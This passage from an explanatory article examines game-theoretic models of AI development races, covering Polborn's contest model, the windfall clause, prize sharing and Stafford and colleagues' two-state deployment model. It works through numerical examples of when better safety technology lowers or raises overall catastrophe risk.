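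This conclusion is about how much an improvement helps, not which companies are safer. Suppose each unit of performance adds 1.67 points of risk. Two careful companies choose a performance of 20, as in the table, and face a risk of 33 percent. Two careless companies ignore the danger and operate at the boundary of 30, where the risk is 50 percent. An improvement then lowers the added risk to 1.11 points per unit. The careless companies stay at 30 and their risk falls by 17 points to 33 percent, while the careful ones move up to 30 and their risk remains at 33 percent. The careless companies benefit more only because they started from a worse position. With any further improvement, the two pairs would face the same risk.

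It would therefore be a mistake to make companies less careful so that safety research has a larger effect. The result is more useful for deciding what else to do alongside the research. If companies are already going as fast as they can, better safety technology lowers risk by itself. If fear of disaster is holding them back, the technology may need to come with a rule that keeps them from using it to go faster.

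### When total risk rises, and when it falls

According to Modeling Cooperation, a safety breakthrough can make disaster more likely in the model only if the improvement applies at every performance level and the function that determines the winner has a particular form. It calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and the result highly unlikely to apply in practice.

Halving the steepness makes every system safer, so the example satisfies the condition about performance levels, but with the ratio form the risk only returns to where it started. With the logistic form, and decisiveness set so that the companies again begin at 10, the same breakthrough would raise the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the logistic form in their own model of technology races. The announcement does not specify a form, so it is hard to judge how restrictive its assumption about the form is. The other assumption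 looks more demanding, because a method that works on today's systems may well fail on much more capable ones.

The model's results are more hopeful when a safety insight does not scale with performance, and Modeling Cooperation lists such insights among the ways safety research can reduce risk. Suppose the breakthrough halves the risk of systems with a performance of up to 10 and does nothing for more capable ones. A company that went above 10 would lose the whole benefit, and the extra chance of winning would not make up for it. Both companies therefore stay at 10, and the risk falls from 33 to 17 percent. Trammell reaches a similar conclusion for a single lab, but in a race the benefit must also outweigh the incentive to overtake a rival.

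Modeling Cooperation also finds that improving only the leader's safety can reduce risk. The companies in the example start level, so suppose just one of them gets the method that halves the steepness. Its performance rises to about 17, with a risk of 28 percent. Its rival moves from 10 to about 11 to keep up, and its risk rises to 38 percent. The company with the method wins 60 percent of the time, so the overall risk is 32 percent, slightly less than the 33 percent when both companies have the method. The improvement is small because the rival becomes more dangerous and still wins 40 percent of the time.

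Improving the laggard's safety technology can lower the overall risk when the leader is at a performance boundary and cannot speed up in response. Suppose the boundary is 20, and each unit of performance adds 0.83 percentage points of risk for the leader and 3.33 for the laggard. The leader operates at 20 and the laggard at about 12, and the overall risk is 25 percent. If the laggard gets the leader's safety method, it also moves up to 20, but the overall risk falls to 17 percent. A method that only halved the laggard's risk per unit of performance would leave the overall risk at about 25 percent, because the laggard would use it to catch up and then win more often.

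These cases make it harder to give general advice about sharing safety research. Publishing a method for everyone has no effect in one version of the example and a large effect in another, depending on how close the companies are to the boundary and how capable the systems covered by the method are. *Information in risky technology races*, a post on a related model, warns readers not to change their views too much based on any specific model, including its own, and urges them to test its assumptions against real races.

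### Safety research that moves the boundary

The claim that safety improvements always reduce risk at the boundary assumes that the boundary is fixed. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety improvement might make researchers more likely to develop technologies that push the boundary outward, a side effect the model ignores. If this happened, some risk compensation would occur, though probably less than when companies operate far below the boundary.

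Suppose the companies are at a performance level of 30 and each unit of performance adds 0.67 points of risk, so the total risk is 20 percent. Halving the risk added per unit would lower the total to 10 percent. If the same research also moved the boundary to 40, the companies would move there too, and the risk would be 13 percent. The boundary would have to double to 60 to cancel the whole gain.

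Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which work on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, might have this effect. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. This training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but also better at tasks such as summarising text. Customers will pay more for a more useful model, and the developer can spend the money on training the next one. More useful systems can also help researchers build later ones.

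Safety research may also produce ideas that help developers build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues cite work by Poli and others on letting models handle longer texts. The developers said it "would not have been possible" without inspiration from research into how models work internally. But Guest and colleagues suspect such accidental contributions are small, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

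A moving boundary can be hard to tell from ordinary risk compensation, since in both cases more capable systems follow a safety method. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell separates the two for human feedback. The method may make a lab comfortable releasing a model it would otherwise have held back, which is risk compensation, or it may help the lab build a model it could not have built before. Only the second effect could occur in a lab that cared nothing about safety.

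Guest and colleagues therefore advise public-interest funders to favour work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Their examples include detecting unusual behaviour and training systems not to seek more power than they need. For findings that could also speed up dangerous capabilities, they suggest sometimes sharing the details only with people building safeguards. They expect this to be the wrong choice in many cases, because it would make the work harder for other scientists to check and build on.

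## Winner-take-all and shared prizes

Polborn's 2025 model covers races in which the winner takes the whole market and races in which the winner gains only a larger share. The amount of risk competitors accept is easy to confuse with how much of a safety improvement they offset by taking more risk.

### The most reckless player sets the danger

In the model, *N* players choose their capability levels at the same time. Reaching a certain threshold triggers a catastrophe, but nobody knows where that threshold is. The players are developing versions of the same technology, so they all face the same threshold. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the highest level anyone chooses, and a second system at that level adds no danger.

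If there is no catastrophe, a ratio contest decides who wins or how the players divide the market. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, losing safely is worth 0, and winning is worth *V*. With *P* as the survival probability,

expected payoff = *P* × (chance of winning) × *V* − (1 − *P*)

A player with *V* = 1 would be indifferent between losing safely and tossing a coin for victory or catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet, which implies a *V* below 1.

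Even players who value winning very differently end up at the same capability level. A player below the highest level can improve its chance of winning by catching up, and this adds no danger because a rival is already exposing everyone to that risk. Only the extra danger keeps players from going higher, and the player with the largest *V* is the most willing to accept it. Polborn proves that, however cautious the other players are, a common level below the maximum is an equilibrium exactly when this player does not want to exceed it.

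A necessary condition for such an equilibrium is

[(*N* − 1)/*N*²] × *mV*/(1 + *V*/*N*) ≤ survival elasticity

where *m* is decisiveness (Polborn writes it as α) and *V* belongs to the most reckless player. The left side is what that player gains from 1 percent more capability, relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. The survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the survival probability from the same 1 percent. If survival falls from 0.6 to 0.588 as capability rises from 100 to 101, the elasticity is about 2.

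Many levels can satisfy this condition. The maximum is always an equilibrium, because a player who held back alone would be less likely to win and would make no one safer. Polborn focuses on the least risky equilibrium, which players would reach if they moved one after another.

Even that equilibrium can be very dangerous. In Polborn's example, each unit of capability adds the same amount of risk, and players value winning at only a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. With two players, his formula gives a risk of about 7 percent when *m* = 3 and 42 percent when *m* = 30. These risks do not depend on how much risk each unit adds. If a safety breakthrough halved that amount, the players would double their capability, leaving the risk unchanged.

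### Two players or many

Polborn also finds that, as long as *V* is at most 1, the risk is highest with two players. With *m* = 30 in the same example, it falls from 42 percent with two players to 21 percent with ten. With more rivals, a small increase in capability is less likely to change who wins, but dying in a catastrophe is just as bad for each player.

When players value winning more, risk can peak at a larger number of players. With *V* = 5, *m* = 1 and the survival function exp(−*C*/*S*), the condition gives a risk of 30 percent for two players, 34 percent for three or four, and 26 percent for ten.

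Unlike Polborn's model, the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that risk rises as labs enter. In its main calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The two models disagree mostly because they treat danger differently. In Polborn's model, a player who goes beyond the others faces the full increase in risk. In Gan's, each lab's research contributes only a fraction of the industry's danger, and this fraction shrinks as labs enter, so each lab has less reason to slow down. When Gan instead fixes the danger from each lab, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

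Polborn's later work also suggests that having more competitors is not always safer. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and makes doom more likely if a firm succeeds. Before breaking up a large AI company, a government would therefore need to know whether several systems are more dangerous than one, and whether the new companies would still have enough resources for safety.

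### Better safety technology in a ratio contest

The following numbers are not Polborn's, but apply his condition to two equal players with *V* = 5 and the survival function exp(−*C*/*S*). The survival elasticity is then *C*/*S*, and the left side of the condition is 5*m*/14. In the least risky equilibrium the two are equal, so

*C* = 5*mS*/14 and risk = 1 − exp(−5*m*/14)

The risk is about 8.5 percent when *m* = 0.25, 30 percent when *m* = 1, and 76 percent when *m* = 4. It does not depend on the level of safety technology, *S*, because capability grows in proportion to *S*.

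These players are unusually reckless. With *V* = 1 and *m* = 1, the risk would be 15 percent, but better safety technology still would not change it.

Now suppose there is a performance boundary at *C* = 2. The players reach it when *S* is 22.4 in the mildest contest, 5.6 in the middle one and 1.4 in the fiercest. Improvements beyond that point lower the risk.

| Safety technology | Risk, *m* = 0.25 | Risk, *m* = 1 | Risk, *m* = 4 |
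|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = 1 | 8.5% | 30% | 76% |
| *S* = 2 | 8.5% | 30% | 63% |
| *S* = 4 | 8.5% | 30% | 39% |
| *S* = 8 | 8.5% | 22% | 22% |
| *S* = 16 | 8.5% | 12% | 12% |
| *S* = 32 | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Safety research begins to reduce risk earliest in the fiercest contest, although the risk there is always at least as high as in the milder ones. A funder who sees safety research reduce risk in a very competitive industry should therefore not expect the same effect where competition is milder and companies still have room to expand.

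Polborn discusses a version in which capability also costs money. A cost that rises steadily with capability has a similar effect to a hard boundary, but a gentler one. With *m* = 1, no boundary, and a cost of 0.25 per unit of capability, the risk in the example falls from 28 percent at *S* = 1 to 23 percent at *S* = 4 and 14 percent at *S* = 16.

The calculation also assumes that players always find the least risky equilibrium. Suppose that with *m* = 1 and *S* = 1 they have settled at the equilibrium *C* = 1, where the risk is 63 percent. If *S* doubles, *C* = 1 is still an equilibrium, and the risk falls to 39 percent if players stay there. Companies that are more reckless than they need to be may therefore keep a safety gain out of habit, whereas companies at the least risky level would have an immediate reason to offset it by taking more risk.

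### Why the form of the contest matters

Suppose instead that the difference in performance decides the winner, as in the logistic form, with *V* = 2, *m* = 2 and a performance boundary at 1. When two players are level, a small lead raises a player's chance of winning by half a percentage point for each hundredth of a unit. At this rate, an extra unit of capability is worth half of what the player would lose in a catastrophe, but it also reduces survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. If *S* is below 2, the danger outweighs the gain, and in the least risky equilibrium both players stay at zero capability and zero risk.

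Once *S* passes 2, the gain outweighs the danger at every common level of capability. Both players go straight to the boundary, and the risk jumps from zero to about 39 percent. Further improvements lower the risk to 22 percent at *S* = 4 and 5 percent at *S* = 20, but never to zero.

In a ratio contest, the chances of winning depend only on the ratio of the players' capabilities. If a safety breakthrough lets both players double their capability at the same risk, and both do, their chances don't change. They face the same choice as before, so they settle at the same risk. In a logistic contest, the chances depend on the gap between the players' capabilities. Doubling both capabilities doubles the gap, which improves the leader's chance of winning, so a safety breakthrough has the same effect as making the contest more decisive.

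The sudden jump comes from assuming that every unit of capability is equally dangerous. If the danger instead grows with the square of capability, so that survival is exp(−*C*²/*S*), the players in the logistic contest raise their capability gradually as *S* rises. Their risk climbs from 6 percent at *S* = 1 to 12 percent at *S* = 2 and 22 percent at *S* = 4, so compensation is still more than full over this range. They reach the boundary at *S* = 4, and risk falls after that. In the ratio contest from the previous example, with *m* = 1 and no boundary, the same survival function gives a constant risk of 16 percent, so compensation is still exactly full.

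Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, found a related difference between ratio and logistic contests over a prize, with no shared danger. In a ratio contest, two sides can never both stay at zero effort in equilibrium, because the smallest effort by one side would raise its success from 50 to 100 percent. In a logistic contest, the same effort brings only a small advantage, so peace can last if the prize is modest and the contest is not too decisive. A side that makes no effort there also keeps some chance of success, which is why a nation might surrender without losing everything.

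An AI company might have many customers without taking any catastrophic risk, but the ratio form treats a company at zero capability, which has the most capable harmless system, as unable to compete. Suppose instead that a harmless system already has a competitive strength of 1, and *C* adds to it. With *V* = 5, *m* = 1, the original survival function and no boundary, the players take no risk until *S* reaches 2.8. The risk is 10 percent at *S* = 4, 21 percent at *S* = 8 and 26 percent at *S* = 16, and it approaches 30 percent. Full compensation in the ratio contest is therefore a special case, and a fairly small change to the assumptions makes safety technology harmful until a boundary takes effect.

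Jia and colleagues show that luck can produce a ratio contest if it multiplies each competitor's performance, and a logistic contest if it adds to or subtracts from that performance. They also point out that taking logarithms turns one form into the other. For example, if an AI company's test score rises by ten points whenever its computing power doubles, a ratio contest in computing power is also a logistic contest in test scores. We therefore can't draw conclusions about risk from the form alone, without knowing how danger rises with the same measure of performance.

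Nobody has measured which combination best describes competition between AI developers. Gan uses a logistic contest over arrival dates, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Halving the contest's decisiveness lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling the decisiveness raises it to 81 percent. Gan estimates that the contest accounts for 44 to 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is. These figures concern the level of risk, not risk compensation.

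### When the prize grows with capability

So far the prize *V* has been fixed, like a market of a given size. But more capable AI might create new markets, cure diseases or increase a state's power, in which case the prize would grow with capability.

Suppose the winner's prize equals the capability of its own system. With two players, the ratio form and no boundary, the least risky equilibrium in the cases below has *C* = (1 + *m*/2)*S* − 2. When *m* = 0, the contest is a lottery.

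| Safety technology | Risk with a contest (*m* = 1) | Risk with a lottery (*m* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| *S* = 2 | 39% | 0% |
| *S* = 4 | 63% | 39% |
| *S* = 8 | 71% | 53% |

Better safety technology now makes a catastrophe more likely in both columns. The lottery gives the same result as Trammell's single lab with *k* = 2, because each player wants a better system for its own sake. In the contest, each player also wants to get ahead.

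Removing competition therefore makes these players safer but does not stop them from compensating. The same would be true of an international project with no rivals, until the benefits of more capability levelled off.

### Sharing a fixed prize

With a fixed prize, the incentive to race depends on the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing. In the earlier ratio contest with *V* = 5 and *m* = 1, the risk is 30 percent. If the winner must give the loser a fifth of the prize, winning is worth 4 and losing safely is worth 1. This shrinks the gap from 5 to 3 without changing the players' average payoff from survival. The risk falls to 19 percent. If the winner gives up two fifths, the risk is 7 percent. With an equal split, neither player has a reason to take any risk.

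The effect of taxing the winner's prize depends on where the money goes. A tax of a fifth of the prize, spent on something neither player values, lowers the risk only from 30 to 28 percent, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing but also leaves both players with less to lose in a disaster. If the money goes to a cause that each player values half as much as keeping it, the risk falls to 25 percent. Giving it to the loser works best because the loser then has more reason to prefer a safe defeat.

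At each of these levels, the risk is the same however good the safety technology is. Sharing the prize lowers the level of risk, while the form of the contest and the boundary determine how much of a safety gain the players lose. In the example with a boundary at 2, sharing delays the point at which safety research starts to help. The players reach the boundary at *S* = 5.6 without sharing, and at about 9.3 if the winner gives up a fifth of the prize. Sharing still makes them safer throughout that interval, so the delay is not a reason to oppose it.

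The two effects are less separate in a logistic contest. In the earlier example with *V* = 2, giving the loser a quarter of the prize halves the gap between winning and losing. The players then stay at zero risk until *S* reaches 4 instead of 2, and jump to 22 percent instead of 39. Here sharing also protects some safety gains that the players would otherwise have offset.

An agreement to share the prize must include the most reckless company. Suppose a reckless company has a stake of *V* = 5 and a cautious one has *V* = 1, with *m* = 1. Cutting the reckless company's stake to 1 lowers the risk from 30 percent to 15 percent, but the risk stays at 30 percent if only the cautious company's stake is cut, to 0.5.

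### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to donate much of their profits to good causes if those profits ever become extremely large. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model by Armstrong and colleagues to study whether the clause would also make a race safer.

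In that model, each company has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its ability minus its safety, and the company with the highest performance wins. The probability of survival equals the winner's level of safety.

Suppose the companies know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. Losing is worth the same to the rival, because at that level of enmity it gets half the leader's safety level. If the leader were any safer, the rival would overtake it. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

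Now suppose every company has pledged half of the prize to causes that they all value 80 percent as much as money they keep. Bova and colleagues call the missing 20 percent "donation enmity", measured on the same scale as enmity towards rivals. A safe win is worth 0.9 instead of 1, but a rival's safe win is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5. The rival has less to gain from overtaking, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65, because its much higher chance of a safe win outweighs the slightly smaller prize.

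A clause pledging the whole prize removes the reason to race, since everyone gets the same from a safe outcome whoever wins. In the paper's main case, with two companies and an enmity of 0.5, the clause reduces the average risk of disaster from 23 percent to zero. The companies prefer the clause to none as long as donation enmity is no more than about 0.4.

Companies become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.67. They would then accept the clause even if they would rather see a rival win than donate the prize. Bova and colleagues warn against making races more dangerous to encourage signatures, because the negotiations might fail and leave everyone worse off.

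The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it. This protects signatories from a rival that keeps all its profits, but it also lets one company block the agreement. A company that enters the race later could also block it, and investors might prefer that company because it can promise them higher returns.

Bova and colleagues also find that companies would usually keep the clause even after learning who was ahead. A leader with a safety level of 0.4 would prefer some clause to none as long as donation enmity was below about 0.71, although it might want a smaller pledge than the one it had signed. A leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway has nothing to gain from the clause.

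This makes it plausible that companies would keep the clause during the race, but it does not show that the winner would pay. After a safe win, the winner has already benefited from its rivals' restraint, and paying would only make it poorer. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but their model does not include one. The promise also has less effect from the start if rivals doubt it. If the companies in the example expect the winner to pay only half its pledge, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to about 0.51 instead of 0.72.

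The windfall clause changes the level of safety in a model where companies do not compensate at all for better safety technology. If a new method halves the performance a company must give up for each unit of safety, the leader in the original example doubles its safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and keeps its performance the same. The method improves survival by the same proportion at every level of performance, so the company, like Trammell's single lab, has no reason to choose a different level. The model's good results for the clause are therefore little evidence on whether it would stop companies from offsetting other kinds of safety gain.

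### Who controls the windfall

The calculations for the windfall clause assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) disputes this. It argues that a chief executive normally controls only a small part of a company's profits, and that a clause could let the same person direct perhaps half of them, as long as the money went to something that counted as philanthropy. For an executive with strong political views, this might be nearly as good as owning the money. Rival executives would see a competitor spend a fortune on causes they opposed, and would lose some of the returns they might have received as shareholders.

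One comment on the post gives the example of a chief executive who owns a tenth of a company. Without a clause requiring donations, the executive gets a tenth of the profits. If the company must donate half its profits, the executive keeps a twentieth of the total and directs half of it to charity. Some executives would prefer that arrangement and would race harder as a result.

The model by Bova and colleagues can show how much this matters. Suppose the pledge is still one half, but the winner values the donated money as much as money it keeps, while the loser values it at only 10 percent. A safe win is still worth 1, but the value of a safe loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The leader's safety drops from 0.4 to about 0.29, so the clause makes disaster more likely.

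The post suggests that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance. They could, for example, promise equal cash payments to everyone in the world, though this would be hard to carry out. Another reader replied that the original proposal would give the money to a trust outside the company's control. The post's author answered that no company seemed to have set up such a legally binding trust, and that managers would probably have a lot of influence over its design. The author also expected little from oversight by boards, which are often weak in technology start-ups. The objection applies much more strongly to a vague promise to benefit humanity than to a binding commitment to pay people whom the winner does not choose.

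### Prizes for coming close

Governments could also offer an intermediate prize for an advanced AI system that falls short of dominating the field, for example by promising to buy it. This can make companies invest more in the race, because they must build a capable system to earn the prize. In the earlier examples, the loser received a payment regardless of its capability.

In a simple example, a company wants the best possible chance of building a dominant system and invests as much as it can without expecting a loss. The system is worth 1, each unit of investment costs 0.05, and an investment of *x* succeeds with probability 0.4*x*/(2 + *x*). The company breaks even at *x* = 6, where its chance of success is 30 percent. If it can also win an intermediate prize of 0.4, with probability 0.5*x*/(2 + *x*), it breaks even at *x* = 10, and its chance of building the dominant system rises to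 33 percent.

An intermediate prize might still be useful if the government paid only for systems that met strict safety requirements. Higher investment could also discourage weaker companies from entering. But companies in the example don't choose how safe to be, and investing more doesn't necessarily mean taking more care. Without conditions, the prize mainly pays companies to keep going.

A tax on the dominant system has the opposite effect. If the government takes half of the system's value and offers no intermediate prize, the company invests only 2 and its chance of success falls to 20 percent. In principle the tax could be higher for more dangerous systems, which would also reward caution. The government would then need to judge the danger in advance, since it could not collect the tax after a disaster. Companies in other countries would also have to face a similar tax.

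## Two states choosing when to deploy

In the earlier models, competitors had to decide how capable a system to deploy and could not delay the decision to learn more. Stafford and colleagues study two states that can learn more about a technology while they wait to deploy it. In their model, better safety technology can make a disaster more likely by leading a state to deploy sooner.

### Waiting, or deploying a weaker or stronger version

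The first state to successfully deploy a new technology, such as a swarm of autonomous drones or an AI system that analyses intelligence, gains a lasting military or political advantage. A disaster harms both states. For example, the AI system might wrongly conclude that an attack is coming and recommend a first strike, starting a war that neither state wanted.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, it sees both states' levels and either waits or deploys a version of the technology. The version can have any capability up to the state's knowledge level, so a state at level 2 can deploy a level 2 version or a weaker level 1 version that it understands better. At the end of the period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

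The risk of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys. A state takes on the full deployment risk if it deploys the strongest version it can build, and a smaller, partial risk if it deploys one level below that. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without any chance of failure or disaster, which makes waiting worthwhile.

Below level 3, a deployment can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. In the main numerical example, a level 1 version fails harmlessly half the time and a level 2 version 5 percent of the time. The partial risk is 5 percent, and each state has a 25 percent chance per period of moving up. If the full deployment risk is 20 percent, a state that gets its turn to deploy faces these odds:

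| Deployment | Wins | Fails harmlessly | Causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 version, by a state at level 2 | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Level 1 version, by a state at level 2 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| Level 1 version, by a state at level 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first. If the versions are equally capable, the order is random. The second state gets a turn only if the first state's version fails harmlessly. A state therefore benefits from deploying a stronger version because it is more likely to win and may end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

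Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing safely is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1. These payoffs follow the scale of enmity that Armstrong and colleagues use, but each is lower by 1. Since *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose safely than suffer a disaster.

### Why the least risky equilibrium

The model can have several equilibria. Suppose both states are at level 2, enmity is 0.3 and the full deployment risk is 25 percent. If each expects the other to deploy the weaker version, neither gains by switching to the stronger one, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 9 percent. But if each expects the other to deploy the stronger version, neither gains by holding back alone, because its rival would then go first and probably win. The chance of disaster in that equilibrium is about 26 percent.

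Stafford and colleagues focus on the equilibrium with the lowest overall risk, which is the chance that the race ever ends in disaster. They accept that real states may fail to coordinate on it, but they want to show that safety improvements can backfire even when mutual suspicion does not push the states into a more dangerous equilibrium. The gap between the safest and most dangerous equilibria is largest when the incentive to cut corners is moderate, because a state's restraint then depends most on what it expects its rival to do.

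### How a safer technology can raise the overall risk

Suppose one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. The full deployment risk determines what they do. The thresholds in the table come from Stafford and colleagues, and the overall risks come from solving the model with their parameters.

| Full deployment risk | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up at level 2 | Overall risk |
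|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Deploys its strongest version | Deploys its strongest version | Deploy their strongest version | Up to 18% |
| About 17% to 20% | Deploys the weaker version | Waits | Deploy their strongest version | 9% to 10% |
| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the weaker version | 4% |

Within the first two rows, the overall risk rises as the technology becomes more dangerous. But when the full deployment risk rises past 17 percent, the laggard decides deploying is too dangerous, and the overall risk drops from about 18 to 9 percent. It drops again, from about 10 to 4 percent, when the full deployment risk passes 20 percent and the leader waits too.

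A safety improvement moves the states up the table. If the full deployment risk falls from 25 to 19 percent, the overall risk rises from 4 to 10 percent. If the full deployment risk falls further, to 16 percent, the overall risk rises to 17 percent. The overall risk would have stayed at 4 percent if the states had kept behaving as they did at 25 percent, because neither was deploying its strongest version. The direct effect of the improvement is therefore zero here, and the behavioural effect accounts for the whole increase.

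The leader waits above 20 percent because its forecast of what both states would deploy in a tie has changed, even though the risk of the weaker version it was deploying has not. Waiting gives the laggard time to catch up, which the leader fears if both states would then deploy their strongest version. Once it expects both to choose the weaker version instead, it has less to fear from a tie and is willing to wait for level 3.

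The laggard's behaviour also affects the leader. At a full deployment risk of 16 percent, the leader would choose the weaker version if the laggard waited. Because the laggard deploys, the leader chooses the stronger version so that it can go first. Just below the 17 percent threshold, this response lowers the overall risk from about 20 percent to 18 percent, because the leader usually wins before the laggard gets a turn. Most of the harm from the safety improvement comes from the laggard's decision to stop waiting.

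Both states end up worse off. When the full deployment risk falls from 25 to 16 percent, the leader's expected payoff falls from −0.10 to −0.18 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41. This could not happen to a developer with no rival, but here neither state can make the other keep behaving as it did before the risk fell.

In this example, the overall risk was 4 percent when the strongest version was too dangerous to use. Even if a very large improvement made that version as safe as the weaker one, with a disaster risk of 5 percent, both states would deploy at every stage and the overall risk would be slightly above 5 percent.

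### What Proposition 1 establishes

Proposition 1 concerns two states that are both at knowledge level 2. It applies if the weaker version's chance of failing harmlessly is in a middle range and the partial deployment risk is low enough. The overall risk then rises with the full deployment risk until the full deployment risk reaches a critical value. At that value, the overall risk drops suddenly, and it stays at the lower level however high the full deployment risk goes.

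With the parameters above and an enmity of 0.3, the drop for two level states is from a little over 20 percent to 9 percent. Stafford and colleagues prove the proposition only for level states. For a race with a leader and a laggard, they rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of parameters.

The drop is sudden because the states have only a few versions to choose from. Competitors that can adjust their speed continuously may respond more gradually. The proposition also does not establish how often real technologies are near the critical value. This matters a lot for policy, because a safety improvement that stays on one side of that value either lowers overall risk or leaves it unchanged.

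### Why enmity changes the value of safety research

Higher enmity makes losing worse, so a state will deploy its strongest version at levels of danger that would deter a less hostile state. The comparison below uses the same parameters, leader and laggard as before.

| Full deployment risk | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
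| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% |

With an enmity of 0.6, both states keep deploying their strongest versions until the full deployment risk reaches about 31 percent. The overall risk then drops from about 33 to 11 percent. The leader never stops deploying the weaker version, so the overall risk is still 8 percent at the bottom of the table.

More hostile states are never safer in the model, and are often in much more danger, but a safety improvement is more likely to help them. Suppose researchers reduce the full deployment risk from 25 to 19 percent. States with an enmity of 0.6 were already deploying the strongest versions they could build, so they cannot respond by going further, and the overall risk falls from 27 to 20 percent. With an enmity of 0.3, the same improvement raises the overall risk from 4 to 10 percent, because these states were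 holding back and now hold back less.

After the improvement, the less hostile pair still faces half the risk that the other pair faces. But if the full deployment risk falls to 10 percent, the less hostile pair stops being more cautious than the other, and both face the same overall risk of 11 percent.

This makes it hard to judge diplomacy and safety research separately. At a full deployment risk of 25 percent, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 would lower the overall risk from 27 to 4 percent, far more than the safety improvement does. But the safety improvement, which lowers the risk when enmity is 0.6, would raise it when enmity is 0.3. A government that succeeded at diplomacy would therefore have reason to reassess its safety research programme.

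### The laggard that cannot afford to wait

In the model, a state that lags behind may be more dangerous than one that is neck and neck with its rival, because it can deploy only technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version with a much lower risk. People often assume instead that rivals cut the most corners when the race is close.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on how much it minds losing and on how well its inferior technology works. Suppose the full deployment risk is 11 percent and the partial risk is 1 percent. The weaker version fails harmlessly 86 percent of the time and the stronger 75 percent, and states have a 1 percent chance per period of moving up. With an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys immediately and the overall risk is about 41 percent. If it had started level with the leader, both would have chosen the weaker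 version and the risk would have been 7 percent. With an enmity of 0.3, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7 percent whether or not the states are level.

A laggard whose technology has almost no chance of success also waits, so helping it partly catch up can make it reckless. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of lessons from nuclear history, lists among the model's insights that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. This is right when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, but wrong when a capable laggard badly wants to avoid losing.

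Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a reckless laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. This finding was exploratory, and players risked only their own payoffs.

Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a laggard catch up or help a leader pull further ahead. They caution against treating either as a general rule. Institutions that build trust, or rewards and penalties that discourage both rivals from deploying, may work better.

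### Which assumptions matter

In one extension, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. For example, the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, and the risk fell mainly on the US itself, where more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents. A state here no longer has a reason to deploy early just to prevent its rival's disaster. Safety improvements still backfire in the numerical examples because each state still wants to win.

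In another extension, the third level is no longer perfectly safe. A state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge faces the same risk at level 3 as at lower levels, although its technology is more likely to work. Waiting is less attractive because it no longer leads to a safe victory. Once at least one state has reached level 3, the overall risk still rises and then falls as the full deployment risk increases.

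The results also hold with more than two states. With three, the safest arrangement can be one leader and two laggards, two leaders and one laggard, or a three-way tie, depending on enmity and on how well the weaker technology works.

A more serious omission is that states cannot choose how hard to work on research. Their knowledge grows at a fixed rate and costs nothing. If they could choose, a safety improvement might also lead them to spend more or less on reaching the next level. A state that found the competition too expensive might deploy early to end it. Stafford and colleagues expect this to be rare, because states usually have other ways to seek an advantage and cannot easily shift most of their resources to research.

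The analysis also covers only equilibria in which both states follow the same rule, do not randomise, and respond only to current knowledge levels. Because of the last restriction, neither state can promise to hold back as long as the other has always held back. Such promises might preserve restraint after a safety improvement, if each state could see what the other had deployed. Randomising could also make changes in behaviour less sudden, since a state near a threshold might deploy only some of the time.

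In the model, the laggard never gives up. Stafford and colleagues suspect that if the race ended once one state fell far enough behind, states would cut the most corners when the laggard was close to dropping out.

### When to share safety research

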